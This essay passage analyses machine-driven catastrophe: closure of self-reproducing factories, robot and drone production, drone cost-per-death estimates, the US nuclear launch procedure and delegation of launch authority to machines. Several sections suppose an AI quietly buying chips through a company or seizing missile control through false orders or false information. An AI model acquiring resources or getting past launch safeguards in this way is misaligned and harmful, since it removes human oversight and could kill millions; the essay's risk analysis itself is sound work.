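Modern experiments have the same limit. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Amira Abdel-Rahman builds robots that look like large inchworms and assemble other robots from magnetic pieces. A program calculates how many robots a job needs and assigns each one to work on the structure, copy itself or build something bigger. But people have to make the pieces first. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, the roboticist Hod Lipson says that runaway replication is not a concern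 for such machines for this reason, though he thinks later ones might overcome the limit.

### Why a factory that is 95% closed still needs outsiders

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a system can make. Abdel-Rahman's robots have a closure of zero, since they assemble parts but make none. The RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own components, has a higher closure, but its owner has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble it. A NASA study in 1980 sketched a factory that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil, but its designers still expected to send some of the most difficult parts, such as electronics, from Earth.

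Suppose that a robot factory makes 95% of its own machinery by weight and buys the rest. If *C* is the closure and *m* is the weight of parts that outsiders supply each year, the most new machinery it can build in a year is

*m* / (1 − *C*)

With a closure *C* of 0.95 and 5 tonnes of outside parts, the factory can build 100 tonnes of machinery. Raising the closure to 0.99 would let it build 500 tonnes from the same 5 tonnes. But if *m*, the mass of outside parts, is zero, the factory can build nothing at any closure below 100%. A stockpile of parts would delay this only until it ran out. After that, the factory couldn't finish any new machines, and its existing ones would begin to wear out.

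The percentage can also make a system look more independent than it is. Computer chips weigh very little, so a factory could make 99.9% of its own parts by weight and still be unable to make the chips that control the rest. Making modern chips takes very pure materials and some of the most complicated machines ever built, whose parts come from thousands of suppliers. The last few per cent are usually the hardest to make, and nobody has built a factory that comes close to making all its own parts.

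However, the outsiders an AI depends on may not object to supplying it. An ordinary factory has low closure and grows anyway because its suppliers want to be paid. A company run by an AI could buy chips in the same way, and the supplier might neither know nor care who placed the order. Low closure is good protection against machines at war with everyone, but it works only if people notice the danger and stop selling, which they are less likely to do while the machines still look like good customers.

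### Could AI-run industry grow quickly?

Hawkins forecasts that nobody will build a self-reproducing factory within a hundred years, but present difficulties are not enough to support that forecast. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he was unimpressed by Tesla's aim of taking raw materials in at one end of a factory and sending finished cars out at the other. He said that companies usually do this by moving their suppliers closer together, and that people are still involved throughout. He was right about what counts as self-reproduction, but he gave no calculation to support the figure of a hundred years.

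The argument for faster growth is that more robots could build more factories, which could build more robots, and that AI could do the design and planning for which companies now need scarce engineers. The growth factor for software copies, 1 + *b* − *d*, also works for robots if *b* is the number of new machines each year as a fraction of the existing stock and *d* is the fraction that wear out. The International Federation of Robotics reports that the stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. About 600,000 were installed, so *b* was roughly 0.13 and *d* roughly 0.04.

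At 9% a year, the stock of robots doubles about every eight years and grows a thousandfold in about 80. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take ten years. The present rate is not a physical limit, because most industrial robots make cars, phones and other goods. If more of them made robots, *b* could be much higher.

But the slowest-growing essential input would eventually limit production. If a country could double its output of robot arms every year but increase its supply of chips or electricity by only 20%, it would soon have arms it could not run. Mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build. AgiBot, which has made 20,000 robots, describes more everyday obstacles in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It regards a working prototype, a design fit for mass production, a supply chain, quality control and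 long-term maintenance as separate challenges.

AI may well shorten the hundred years a great deal, since much of the work is engineering that software could learn to do. But a factory that needs no people still looks very unlikely in the next few years.

### Could people simply stop building them?

People can stop supplying robots, and sometimes do. In July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and related components, citing national security and cybersecurity. Workers at the South Korean carmaker Hyundai organised a strike against the use of robots. Krüger and Dolriis argued that people might act similarly on a larger scale, choosing not to develop dangerous robots even if they could.

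However, the American ban kept certain machines out of only one country. It did not stop companies from making them in China, which has more than 140 makers of humanoid robots. A general halt would need competing companies and governments to agree, and each would lose money or military strength by stopping first. Even after a halt, the five million industrial robots already in use would keep working for as long as people maintained them.

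Timing matters most, because a robot population that grows gradually gives people time to react, as gradual growth in software copies does. They must still see the danger and be willing to make the sacrifices needed to stop it. Stopping production is therefore a real defence against a growing robot population, but it would do almost nothing against a nuclear arsenal that has already been built.

### Drones that cost $400 per death

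Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, thinks small armed drones could soon amount to an arsenal of this kind. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, he describes a tiny drone, built from a bullet and the components of a smartphone, that finds and kills a person without a pilot. He suggests mass production could bring the price down to $100 per drone. If half the drones succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to pay for delivery gives $400 per death, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones for such an attack might fit in one shipping container.

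Aguirre calls some of these drones weapons of mass destruction because one person with very little support could use them to directly cause a great many deaths. Rifles and tanks do not qualify, since killing more people with them takes more soldiers, whereas one person could release any number of autonomous drones. He adds that the drones are easier to hide than nuclear weapons, leave buildings intact, and could let attackers choose victims by ethnic group or uniform, all of which might make their use more likely.

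Maas and colleagues take the estimate seriously but doubt that swarms could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They find swarms somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million. If each warhead killed 200,000 people, the toll Aguirre gives for a 100-kiloton explosion over San Francisco, the missile would cost about $80 per death, excluding development. They also cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. The smallest drones also have little range, power or room for explosives.

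They admit that these limits could change. People bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, so an industry that switched entirely to weapons might reach the necessary scale. The US Navy has discussed defences against swarms of a million drones. Alexey Turchin, another researcher they cite, suggests that drones would have to cost less than $1 each before swarms became a global danger, and thinks that even then they would be unlikely to threaten human survival.

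### What the war in Ukraine adds

The 2019 production forecast now looks too low. In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Most are small and cheap, unlike the larger military aircraft that the forecast probably covered. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports a serving soldier's estimate of 8 to 9 million first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by live video from the drone's camera, in 2026. That estimate excludes bombers and interceptors.

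The war also provides a rough test of Aguirre's 50% success rate. Ukraine's defence ministry credits drones with killing or wounding 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). At 10 million a year, Ukraine would have made about 8.2 million drones in that time, or 27 for each casualty. Ukrainian commanders say up to 70% of Russian casualties are now deaths (UNITED24 Media, *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*). If that share applies to drone attacks, each death took about 40 drones, compared with the two Aguirre assumed.

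The comparison is crude, and all the figures come from one side in the war. Many Ukrainian drones watch the front, attack vehicles or are still in storage, so 40 is probably too high for a weapon designed only to kill people. Soldiers also expect drones and take cover, while civilians in an unprepared city would not. Two is best read as an optimistic figure for the attacker, and 40 as a pessimistic one.

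| Deaths | Cost at $400 per death | Ukrainian output needed at 2 drones per death | Ukrainian output needed at 40 drones per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $400 million | 10 weeks | 4 years |
| 10 million | $4 billion | 2 years | 40 years |
| 800 million (10% of humanity) | $320 billion | 160 years | 3,200 years |
| 8 billion (everyone) | $3.2 trillion | 1,600 years | 32,000 years |

The dispute is about the first two rows of the table. A large drone industry could supply enough drones to kill a million people even at the pessimistic figure of 40 drones per death, and they would cost only about $8 billion. Production limits are therefore much weaker evidence for doubt than they were in 2023. Killing hundreds of millions would take an implausibly large number of drones unless production grows enormously. Killing everyone would take more than the table suggests, because the last survivors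 would be scattered, hidden and prepared.

Other parts of the answer from Maas and colleagues are stronger. Someone has to carry short-range drones close to their victims in several regions of the world without anyone noticing the stockpile. Defenders can jam the drones, shoot them down or attack the factories. Most of Ukraine's drones still need pilots, so they fail Aguirre's test that one person could carry out an attack alone. The war shows that states can mass-produce drones, but not that they can safely let software control millions of them. Ukraine's drone industry also relies on foreign money and components, and it is far from the closure it would need to reproduce itself.

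### Escalation to nuclear war

Aguirre suspects that, at least in the medium term, autonomous weapons that cannot replicate would create a risk of global catastrophe mainly by escalating a conflict to nuclear war. He agrees with Hawkins to that extent, but he does not conclude that machines that cannot replicate are safe.

The mechanism he describes begins when autonomous weapons fight each other. Commanders want to be able to predict what their own weapons will do, but an enemy can exploit predictable weapons, so designers have a reason to make them hard to predict. Each side also gains from reacting faster than the other. The resulting battle could be impossible to foresee and too fast for anyone to intervene, and a commander who slowed the weapons down to let people talk would risk losing.

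Aguirre then puts the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at between 0.5% and 20%, based on existing estimates, and the deaths in its first year at 1 to 7 billion. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its present value, the low end would rise by 0.05 percentage points, and 0.05% of a billion is 500,000 expected deaths. The high end would rise by 2 points, adding about 140 million expected deaths. This wide range mostly reflects uncertainty about the probability of war, and the death tolls are disputed too. But even the lowest figure is larger than the number of soldiers' lives he thinks such weapons could save, which is tens of thousands at most.

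A few hundred drones attacking an early-warning radar or a missile base could be more likely to start a nuclear war than a million drones over a battlefield, if the attack led a government to believe that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

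## How a missile launch is ordered and what sole control by a machine would mean

A government that feared losing its missiles to an incoming attack would have less than half an hour to fire them. The United States designed its launch procedure around that deadline, and former officials have described the procedure almost minute by minute. One person decides whether to launch, and many others carry out the order, so Hawkins's reassurance that launching a nuclear missile takes more than one person applies only to carrying out the order.

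### An American launch, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, by former missile launch officer Blair (2019), gives the most precise public timetable. It counts the minutes from a hypothetical Russian launch of ballistic missiles at the United States.

Within a minute, American satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines and automatically send the data to warning teams at several command centres. These include the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, and Strategic Command, which is responsible for the American nuclear forces. The teams at these two commands have about three minutes, until minute 4, to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. Ground radars cannot confirm the attack until minutes 10 to 15. The radars matter because they work on a different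 physical principle from the satellites (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*), so one fault is unlikely to mislead both.

If confidence is medium or high, staff bring the president into an emergency conference between minutes 4 and 9, along with any senior advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and their consequences. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the briefing can be as short as 30 seconds, and that in some exercises and real incidents none of the advisers joined the call in time.

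The president has from minute 10 to minute 17 to decide. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing a short menu of prepared strikes. The president can choose one, ask for a different plan if there is time, or wait. According to the Congressional Research Service, nobody else has to agree, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. This presidential sole authority has been official policy since 1948. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* traces it to President Truman's wish to limit what his generals could do.

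The president has sole authority to order a launch but not sole control of the missiles, because other people have to launch them. The president tells the Pentagon's command centre which option to carry out and reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves only that the speaker is the president. This takes about half a minute. Officers then write and send an encrypted message of about 150 characters by minute 20. It contains the war plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crews in underground control centres check its authentication codes against the ones in their safes, set the targets, unlock the missiles and turn their keys by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes, and the first Russian warheads land at about minute 27.

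This timetable leaves almost no spare time. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, before the president's time to decide had run out. The president could still wait to retaliate until after the attack, because American submarines would probably survive it. But Blair argues that the procedure pushes the president towards an immediate launch, and he still considered the risk of a mistaken launch significant.

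A president can also order a strike when there is no sign of an attack, in which case there is no deadline. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would first have asked his own staff why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. Officers could ask questions, bring in advisers and refuse an illegal order. Blair found such assurances unconvincing. The Pentagon normally sends the order straight to the crews, so a general who objected afterwards would almost certainly be too late to stop it.

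### What the two-person rule prevents

Under the two-person rule, nobody can launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a control centre for the Minuteman III, the only American ICBM, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment. The switches in one Cold War control centre were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The two officers together cast only one vote. A launch requires two votes, either from two crews or from one crew and an airborne command post.

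Five two-officer crews share control of each squadron of 50 missiles. An unauthorised launch from underground would require at least four of these officers to conspire and to obtain unlock codes that they do not hold. Blocking an authorised launch can take more people. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles could still launch if six officers refused, because the other four might make up two complete crews. Four refusals would be enough if each came from a different crew, but it would take seven to block the launch in every case.

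Even if each officer independently had a 30% chance of refusing, two or more crews would still vote to launch about 80% of the time. The real chance of refusal is surely far lower, because the Air Force screens these officers for their willingness to turn the keys. If the crews failed altogether, an aircraft could launch the missiles by radio.

The rule therefore protects well against a rogue crew but poorly against a bad order from the president. If a machine replaced the president but not the crews, they would probably offer little resistance as long as its orders carried the right codes.

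### Russia and China

Russia's procedure seems to involve more people at the top. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase for communicating about a launch, and the General Staff passes the order to the forces. It is not publicly known whether the president needs either of the other two to agree. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system meant to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was killed. In *Nukes and AI*, Schneider and two former American officials discuss why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not.

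In China, launch authority lies with the Central Military Commission, which President Xi Jinping chairs, but outsiders do not know whether he could order a launch alone. For decades China stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so crews would have had to fit them before a launch, which would have slowed down a human or a machine trying to launch quickly. China now keeps more missiles ready to launch, so this delay is disappearing for part of the force. China's official policy is still never to use nuclear weapons first.

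### What machines already do

Software already performs many of the early tasks in the American procedure, but people make almost all of the decisions. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated because they detect and track possible launches but rely on people to interpret the results. In 2024, the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026, a Pentagon technology unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

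| Link | What machines do now | What would have to change for a machine to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars find and track missiles | Very little |
| Assessment | Computers filter data and predict where missiles will land | The machine's confidence rating would go out without an officer's judgement |
| Conference and decision | Secure equipment connects the participants | The state would have to give the machine launch authority |
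| Authentication and order | Equipment encrypts and transmits the message | The machine would need valid codes and a way to send orders without the Pentagon's officers |
| Launch | Computers in the control centres target the missiles and register the votes | Engineers would have to replace the keys and switches that people turn by hand |

A president could announce that a machine had launch authority, but the machine would still depend on officers to turn the keys. To give the machine sole control, the state would have to rebuild the launch equipment as well as change the rules.

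AI may be spreading more slowly in this equipment than in the rest of the armed forces. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Dumbacher likewise expects most current upgrades to American nuclear systems to replace analogue equipment with digital, without necessarily adding AI. She sees nuclear planning, intelligence data and early warning as the likely exceptions.

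### A scale of delegation

A state could hand over the decision gradually. The table lists the possible arrangements in order, and its last column shows what happens if the people involved are dead, out of contact or too slow.

| Level of delegation | What the machine does | What people can still do | If nobody responds in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting sensor data | Picks out possible missiles | Interpret the data, decide and launch | No launch |
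| Recommending | Judges the threat or proposes a response | Reject the advice | No launch |
| Launching unless a person objects | Prepares a launch and waits for a set time | Cancel it | Launch |
| Launching under preset conditions | Launches when its data match conditions that people chose earlier | Change the conditions or switch the machine off beforehand | Launch, if the conditions appear to hold |
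| Sole control | Decides whether, when and at whom to launch, and does so | Nothing | The machine decides |

The United States is somewhere between the sorting and recommending levels. Its 2025 defence act sets out a policy of keeping "positive human actions" in the president's nuclear decisions, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. That policy is incompatible with the last three levels.

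If a machine only recommends a launch, a person still makes the decision, but perhaps only formally. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a machine's conclusion. Her examples include the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 even though people were in the loop. A president with seven minutes to decide on a machine's confident recommendation would be in a similar position.

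The largest step on the scale is from a machine that recommends a launch to one that launches unless a person objects, because silence then means consent. Blair describes advisers who failed to join emergency calls. Under the present procedure, there is no launch order if nobody can reach the president, but a machine that could act unless someone objected would launch nuclear missiles after the same missed call.

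The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. Senate, similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The definition includes weapons that an operator can interrupt, so a missile system that launched unless someone objected would be autonomous even if an officer were watching it and could cancel the launch.

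Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, mention a more extreme design, a dead hand that would launch automatically unless someone sent it a coded cancellation at regular intervals. If a cancellation were due every day and one in 100,000 failed to arrive because of illness, a lost code or a broken cable, the chance of at least one accidental launch in ten years would be about 3.6%.

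A machine that may launch only under preset conditions must still judge whether those conditions hold, using the same sensors that would mislead a person. If nobody can stop the launch after that, the arrangement is close to sole control. The main difference is that people chose the conditions calmly and in advance, which makes the arrangement look safer.

### The refusals that sole control would remove

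Sole control by a machine would remove the president and several other people who can each stop a launch. These people make different judgments. The warning teams judge whether the missiles are real. The president decides whether to respond, and how. Officers at the command centre check whether the order is genuine and, if it comes without warning, whether it is legal. The crews check that the codes match, and a few might refuse on grounds of conscience.

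Sole control would also remove informal checks. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officers to consult him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, before acting on a nuclear order. The instruction was legally doubtful and may not have worked, but it was possible only because the president needed other people to launch the missiles.

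A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of what the extra people contribute. Suppose that the warning teams dismiss 90% of false warnings, and that the president declines to launch in 90% of the cases that remain. Suppose also that the command centre stops 10% of the mistaken orders and the crews stop 5% of those that reach them. The share of false warnings that end in a launch is then

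0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0086

or about 1 in 117. A machine with sole control that was exactly as good as the warning teams would launch on 1 in 10. To match the whole chain, it would have to make nearly 12 times fewer mistakes than the warning teams.

The calculation overstates the safety of the present system because it treats the refusals as independent. The president relies on what the warning teams report, and the crews see only the order. Nearly all of the protection in the example comes from the warning teams and the president. This is consistent with how little people later in the chain can do once a valid order is on its way. A state that automated only the assessment and the decision would still have officers turning keys, but it would lose most of its protection against a mistaken launch.

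### Granted and seized control

A state grants control when it deliberately gives a machine the authority and equipment to launch. A machine seizes control if it gets past the safeguards without the state's consent, whether for its own aims or for a person using it.

To seize an arsenal, a machine would have to be extremely capable, and it or its user would have to be trying to get the missiles. But a state could give control of its missiles to a mediocre program with no aims at all.

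Seizing the missiles would be hard mainly because they are isolated. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* quotes Air Force officers who say that the launch complex is usually self-contained and does not connect to outside computers. Much of the equipment is also too old for most modern computers to communicate with, which one officer calls "protection through antiquity". The article is an older piece by the Air Force's public affairs staff, who have an interest in reassuring readers, but independent analysts broadly agree. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not networked and that the United States divides them among silos, submarines and bombers. An intruder who overcame the safeguards on one would still face separate safeguards on the others.

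A missile system is also much harder to break into than the deliberately vulnerable computers in Palisade Research's tests. It has guards, encryption, separate codes and hand-operated keys, which a program cannot turn.

Analysts have three main worries all the same:

- **Modernisation.** Knight-Boyle warns that the old command system was largely invulnerable to cyberattack because it had no internet connection, and that newer digital equipment will be more exposed.
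- **False orders.** The crews check codes, and the codes come from the command centres, so a crew cannot tell for itself whether the president really gave the order. Blair thought the danger of an intruder producing a false presidential command was growing.
- **False information.** Dumbacher regards inaccurate data in the intelligence or command system as the key risk from AI. This danger comes from influence and does not require control of the missiles.

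A false launch order could come from a mistake as well as from a skilled intruder. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one. American submarines have some protection, because they would surface to confirm a launch order that arrived without any earlier increase in alert. Missile crews have only about two minutes and no such step. Under one proposal, before the United States could use nuclear weapons first, the defence secretary would have to confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. This would give two more people the chance to refuse, though only when there was time to consult them.

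For the near future, a machine therefore seems more likely to be given sole control by a government than to seize it. To seize the missiles, it would have to defeat every safeguard, while a government could remove them all. This judgement depends partly on secret details, and it could change as digital equipment replaces the old systems and AI gets better at finding weaknesses.

### What control of the ICBMs leaves out

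A machine with sole control of every American ICBM would control only part of the American nuclear arsenal. As many as 400 of these Minuteman missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of an order. Submarines carry more warheads but need about 15 minutes to begin launching, and four officers on each boat reportedly have to take part. Bombers need eight to twelve hours to reach the point where they can attack, and their crews can turn back on the way.

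People would therefore keep a large nuclear force of their own, but it would be of little use against the machine. Threatening a city would hardly deter a program, and a nuclear strike on the control centres would mean bombing their own country. Cutting the links between the machine and the silos would work much better, if they had time and the machine was not already threatening to launch.

The machine would not control the other eight nuclear-armed states either. It could start a war, but people in other countries would decide how large the war became. If it fired hundreds of missiles at Russia, Russian leaders would see an American attack and have no obvious way to know that no American had ordered it. The US government could call Moscow and explain, but it would have less than half an hour to convince Russian leaders, who would have good reason to suspect a trick.

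## Why a state might let a machine launch, and the promises not to

The usual reason a government might give up the decision to launch is fear of decapitation, a surprise attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system to guard against this in the 1980s, and in 2019 two analysts proposed a more ambitious one for the United States. Most nuclear-armed states now promise to keep people in control, but their promises differ, and outsiders have almost no way to check them.

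### Why a threat to retaliate might need a machine

A country deters a nuclear attack by convincing the enemy that it would retaliate. If only its leaders can order a launch, the enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing them first. The threat is therefore credible only if the country could still order a launch after its leaders were dead.

Leaders who survived an attack might not retaliate either. Retaliation would bring nobody back, would kill millions of people in the other country, and might provoke another attack on the survivors at home. So before a war, a government wants the enemy to believe that an attack would bring retaliation, even though it might not want to retaliate after one.

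The economist Thomas Schelling treated this as a problem of commitment, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies his reasoning to automated launch. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash. A leader who switches on an automatic launch system makes a similar commitment, because a computer will retaliate even when retaliation is pointless, unless somebody programs it to take that into account. The tactic fails if the other driver doesn't see the wheel being thrown out, and if both drivers try it, they crash.

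In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme version of this idea, which he called a "doomsday machine". A computer would be connected to a device that could kill everyone on Earth, and programmed to set it off if the Soviet Union attacked. Nobody could frighten, bribe or persuade the machine, so it would deter an attack very well. Kahn still thought it unacceptable, because a single failure would kill far too many people and nobody could stop the machine.

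### A payoff example

A small example with invented numbers shows what automation gains and what it costs. Suppose that an enemy values a successful surprise attack at +10, an attack followed by retaliation at −100, and peace at 0. If *r* is the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth

10 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r*

on average. Suppose also that a mistaken launch would start a war that costs the defender 100, and that people make such mistakes less often than the machine does.

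| | People decide | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation after a decapitating attack | 5% | 95% |
| Value of the attack to the enemy | +4.5 | −94.5 |
| Chance of a mistaken launch in a year | 0.1% | 1% |
| Defender's expected loss from mistakes in a year | 0.1 | 1 |

The machine makes a tempting attack disastrous for the attacker, but it also makes the defender's expected loss from mistakes ten times as large. Whether the machine is worth having depends on how likely a deliberate attack would be without it. In a quiet year, with a 0.1% chance of attack, the machine would raise the total chance of war from about 0.2% to about 1%. In a crisis with a 5% chance of attack, it would lower the total from about 5.1% to about 1%, provided the crisis did not make the machine's mistakes more likely. A state that accepted this reasoning might build the machine and keep it switched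 off most of the time.

The attack also stops being worthwhile once *r* exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. An enemy who already expects a 20% chance of retaliation has no reason to attack, so giving the defender a machine would add mistakes without strengthening deterrence.

### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

Soviet leaders began to fear decapitation in the late 1970s, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the subject, told Daily Kos (2009). NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Vitalii Kataev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) that he thought the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow, because they could not reach most Soviet missiles. Nearly everyone the project interviewed on the Soviet side had believed the United States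 was preparing a first strike, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

The Soviet response included a system called Perimeter. An attack could cut the cables and radio links between Moscow and the missile crews, so Perimeter used command missiles that transmitted the launch order directly to the silos as they flew. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about 40 minutes later an ICBM left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites monitored the launch, but it attracted little attention. Perimeter went into service in January 1985.

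Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into the Soviet launch procedure. In peacetime the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels but did not order a launch. The command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch later, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre were gone.

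The IEEE Spectrum article *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that if Perimeter detected an explosion but still had a link to the General Staff, it waited, probably for 15 minutes to an hour. If there were no more signs of attack, it shut down, on the assumption that someone in authority was alive. If the link went dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker.

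On this account, the sensors, the checks and the transfer of authority were automatic, but people had to switch the system on and the duty crew had to decide whether to launch. Perimeter moved the decision from the leaders to a few officers in a bunker and did not give a machine sole control.

Others who knew or had studied the system described something closer to Kahn's machine. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines in 1992 that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the command missiles, so that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was off and that people would activate it only in a crisis. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, made a similar claim in public in 1993, and The Independent reported that other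 specialists thought it unlikely but possible.

Podvig disagrees about how the system operated. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on a fully automatic mode in a period of danger and telling the enemy they had done so. The leadership did not support the idea enough to adopt it, and the system never operated in that mode.

Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, so he was in a position to know, but the record of his interview is a summary made from notes. Podvig's documents are better evidence of what the leadership approved. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because engineers could have built an automatic mode that nobody ever turned on. Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom the officers in the reserve post had. If they had orders to launch whenever the conditions held, they might have behaved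 much like a machine.

A secret system could not deter the United States, and the Soviet Union never tried to explain its command procedures to the Americans. Two men involved with Perimeter gave another reason for building it, in a Wired magazine passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. They said it was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter could therefore have made a mistaken launch less likely, the opposite of what the payoff example predicts for automation, because it was supposed to wait for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than radar signals.

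### The proposal for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin argue that new weapons leave the president too little time to respond. They quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes, about a fifth of an ICBM's flight time. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy the command system before it could send an order.

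They consider three ways out that do not involve AI:

- **A stronger second strike.** The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways, accept that it might have to absorb an attack, and retaliate afterwards. Many Americans would die before the response.
- **Pre-emption.** It could improve its intelligence and attack first when an enemy seemed about to launch. The two analysts call this contrary to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society.
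- **Equal danger.** It could place missiles close to Russia and China so that their leaders had just as little time, and hope that this led to an arms control treaty. One power could ruin the plan by refusing to take part.

Their fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, chooses among responses the president has approved in advance, and directs the launch. They say it would go well beyond Perimeter, because it would assess the incoming threat and select the response itself. It would also have to act before the enemy's weapons landed, without waiting for explosions to confirm the attack. They admit that AI has failed in many ways and say their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, whichever solution the country adopts. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, nonetheless summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button.

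A few weeks later, the weapons analyst O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), arguing that the new Russian weapons change little. The Avangard, a warhead that glides and manoeuvres after a rocket launches it, is slower over a long route than an ordinary ICBM warhead, so it gives the president more time. The Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo, could threaten a port but not a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but have been for decades.

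Analysts still disagree about how much gliding weapons would shorten the time for a decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says they could cut it to less than ten minutes by avoiding sensors on the way. They probably can avoid ground radars, but American satellites would detect the large rocket that launches an Avangard as quickly as they would any ICBM. The president would therefore know early that something was coming, even if nobody could tell where it would land.

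O'Brien also doubts that a machine could understand a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays the board game Go better than any person, but both players can see every piece. In a crisis, the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and destroy some of them. People would struggle with that too, but he sees no sign that a computer would do better. He also cites an old IBM training document, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

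### Why submarines make speed unnecessary

The strongest part of O'Brien's reply is that the United States always has some ballistic missile submarines hidden at sea, which an attack on Washington would not destroy. If the submarines can retaliate a day later, the country does not need a machine that can retaliate within six minutes.

They would still need an order. O'Brien suggests a "letter of last resort", a British practice in which the prime minister writes sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if the government no longer exists. Mobile command posts, or a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, would also help. Like a dead hand, the letter can allow retaliation after the government is gone, but a person still takes the last step.

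A captain could refuse to follow the letter, so this commitment is weaker than a machine's, but the difference hardly matters in the payoff example. The enemy needs to expect only a 9% chance of retaliation to be better off at peace, so a single captain with a 10% chance of launching would be enough. If four submarines are at sea and each captain independently has a 50% chance of launching, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 94%.

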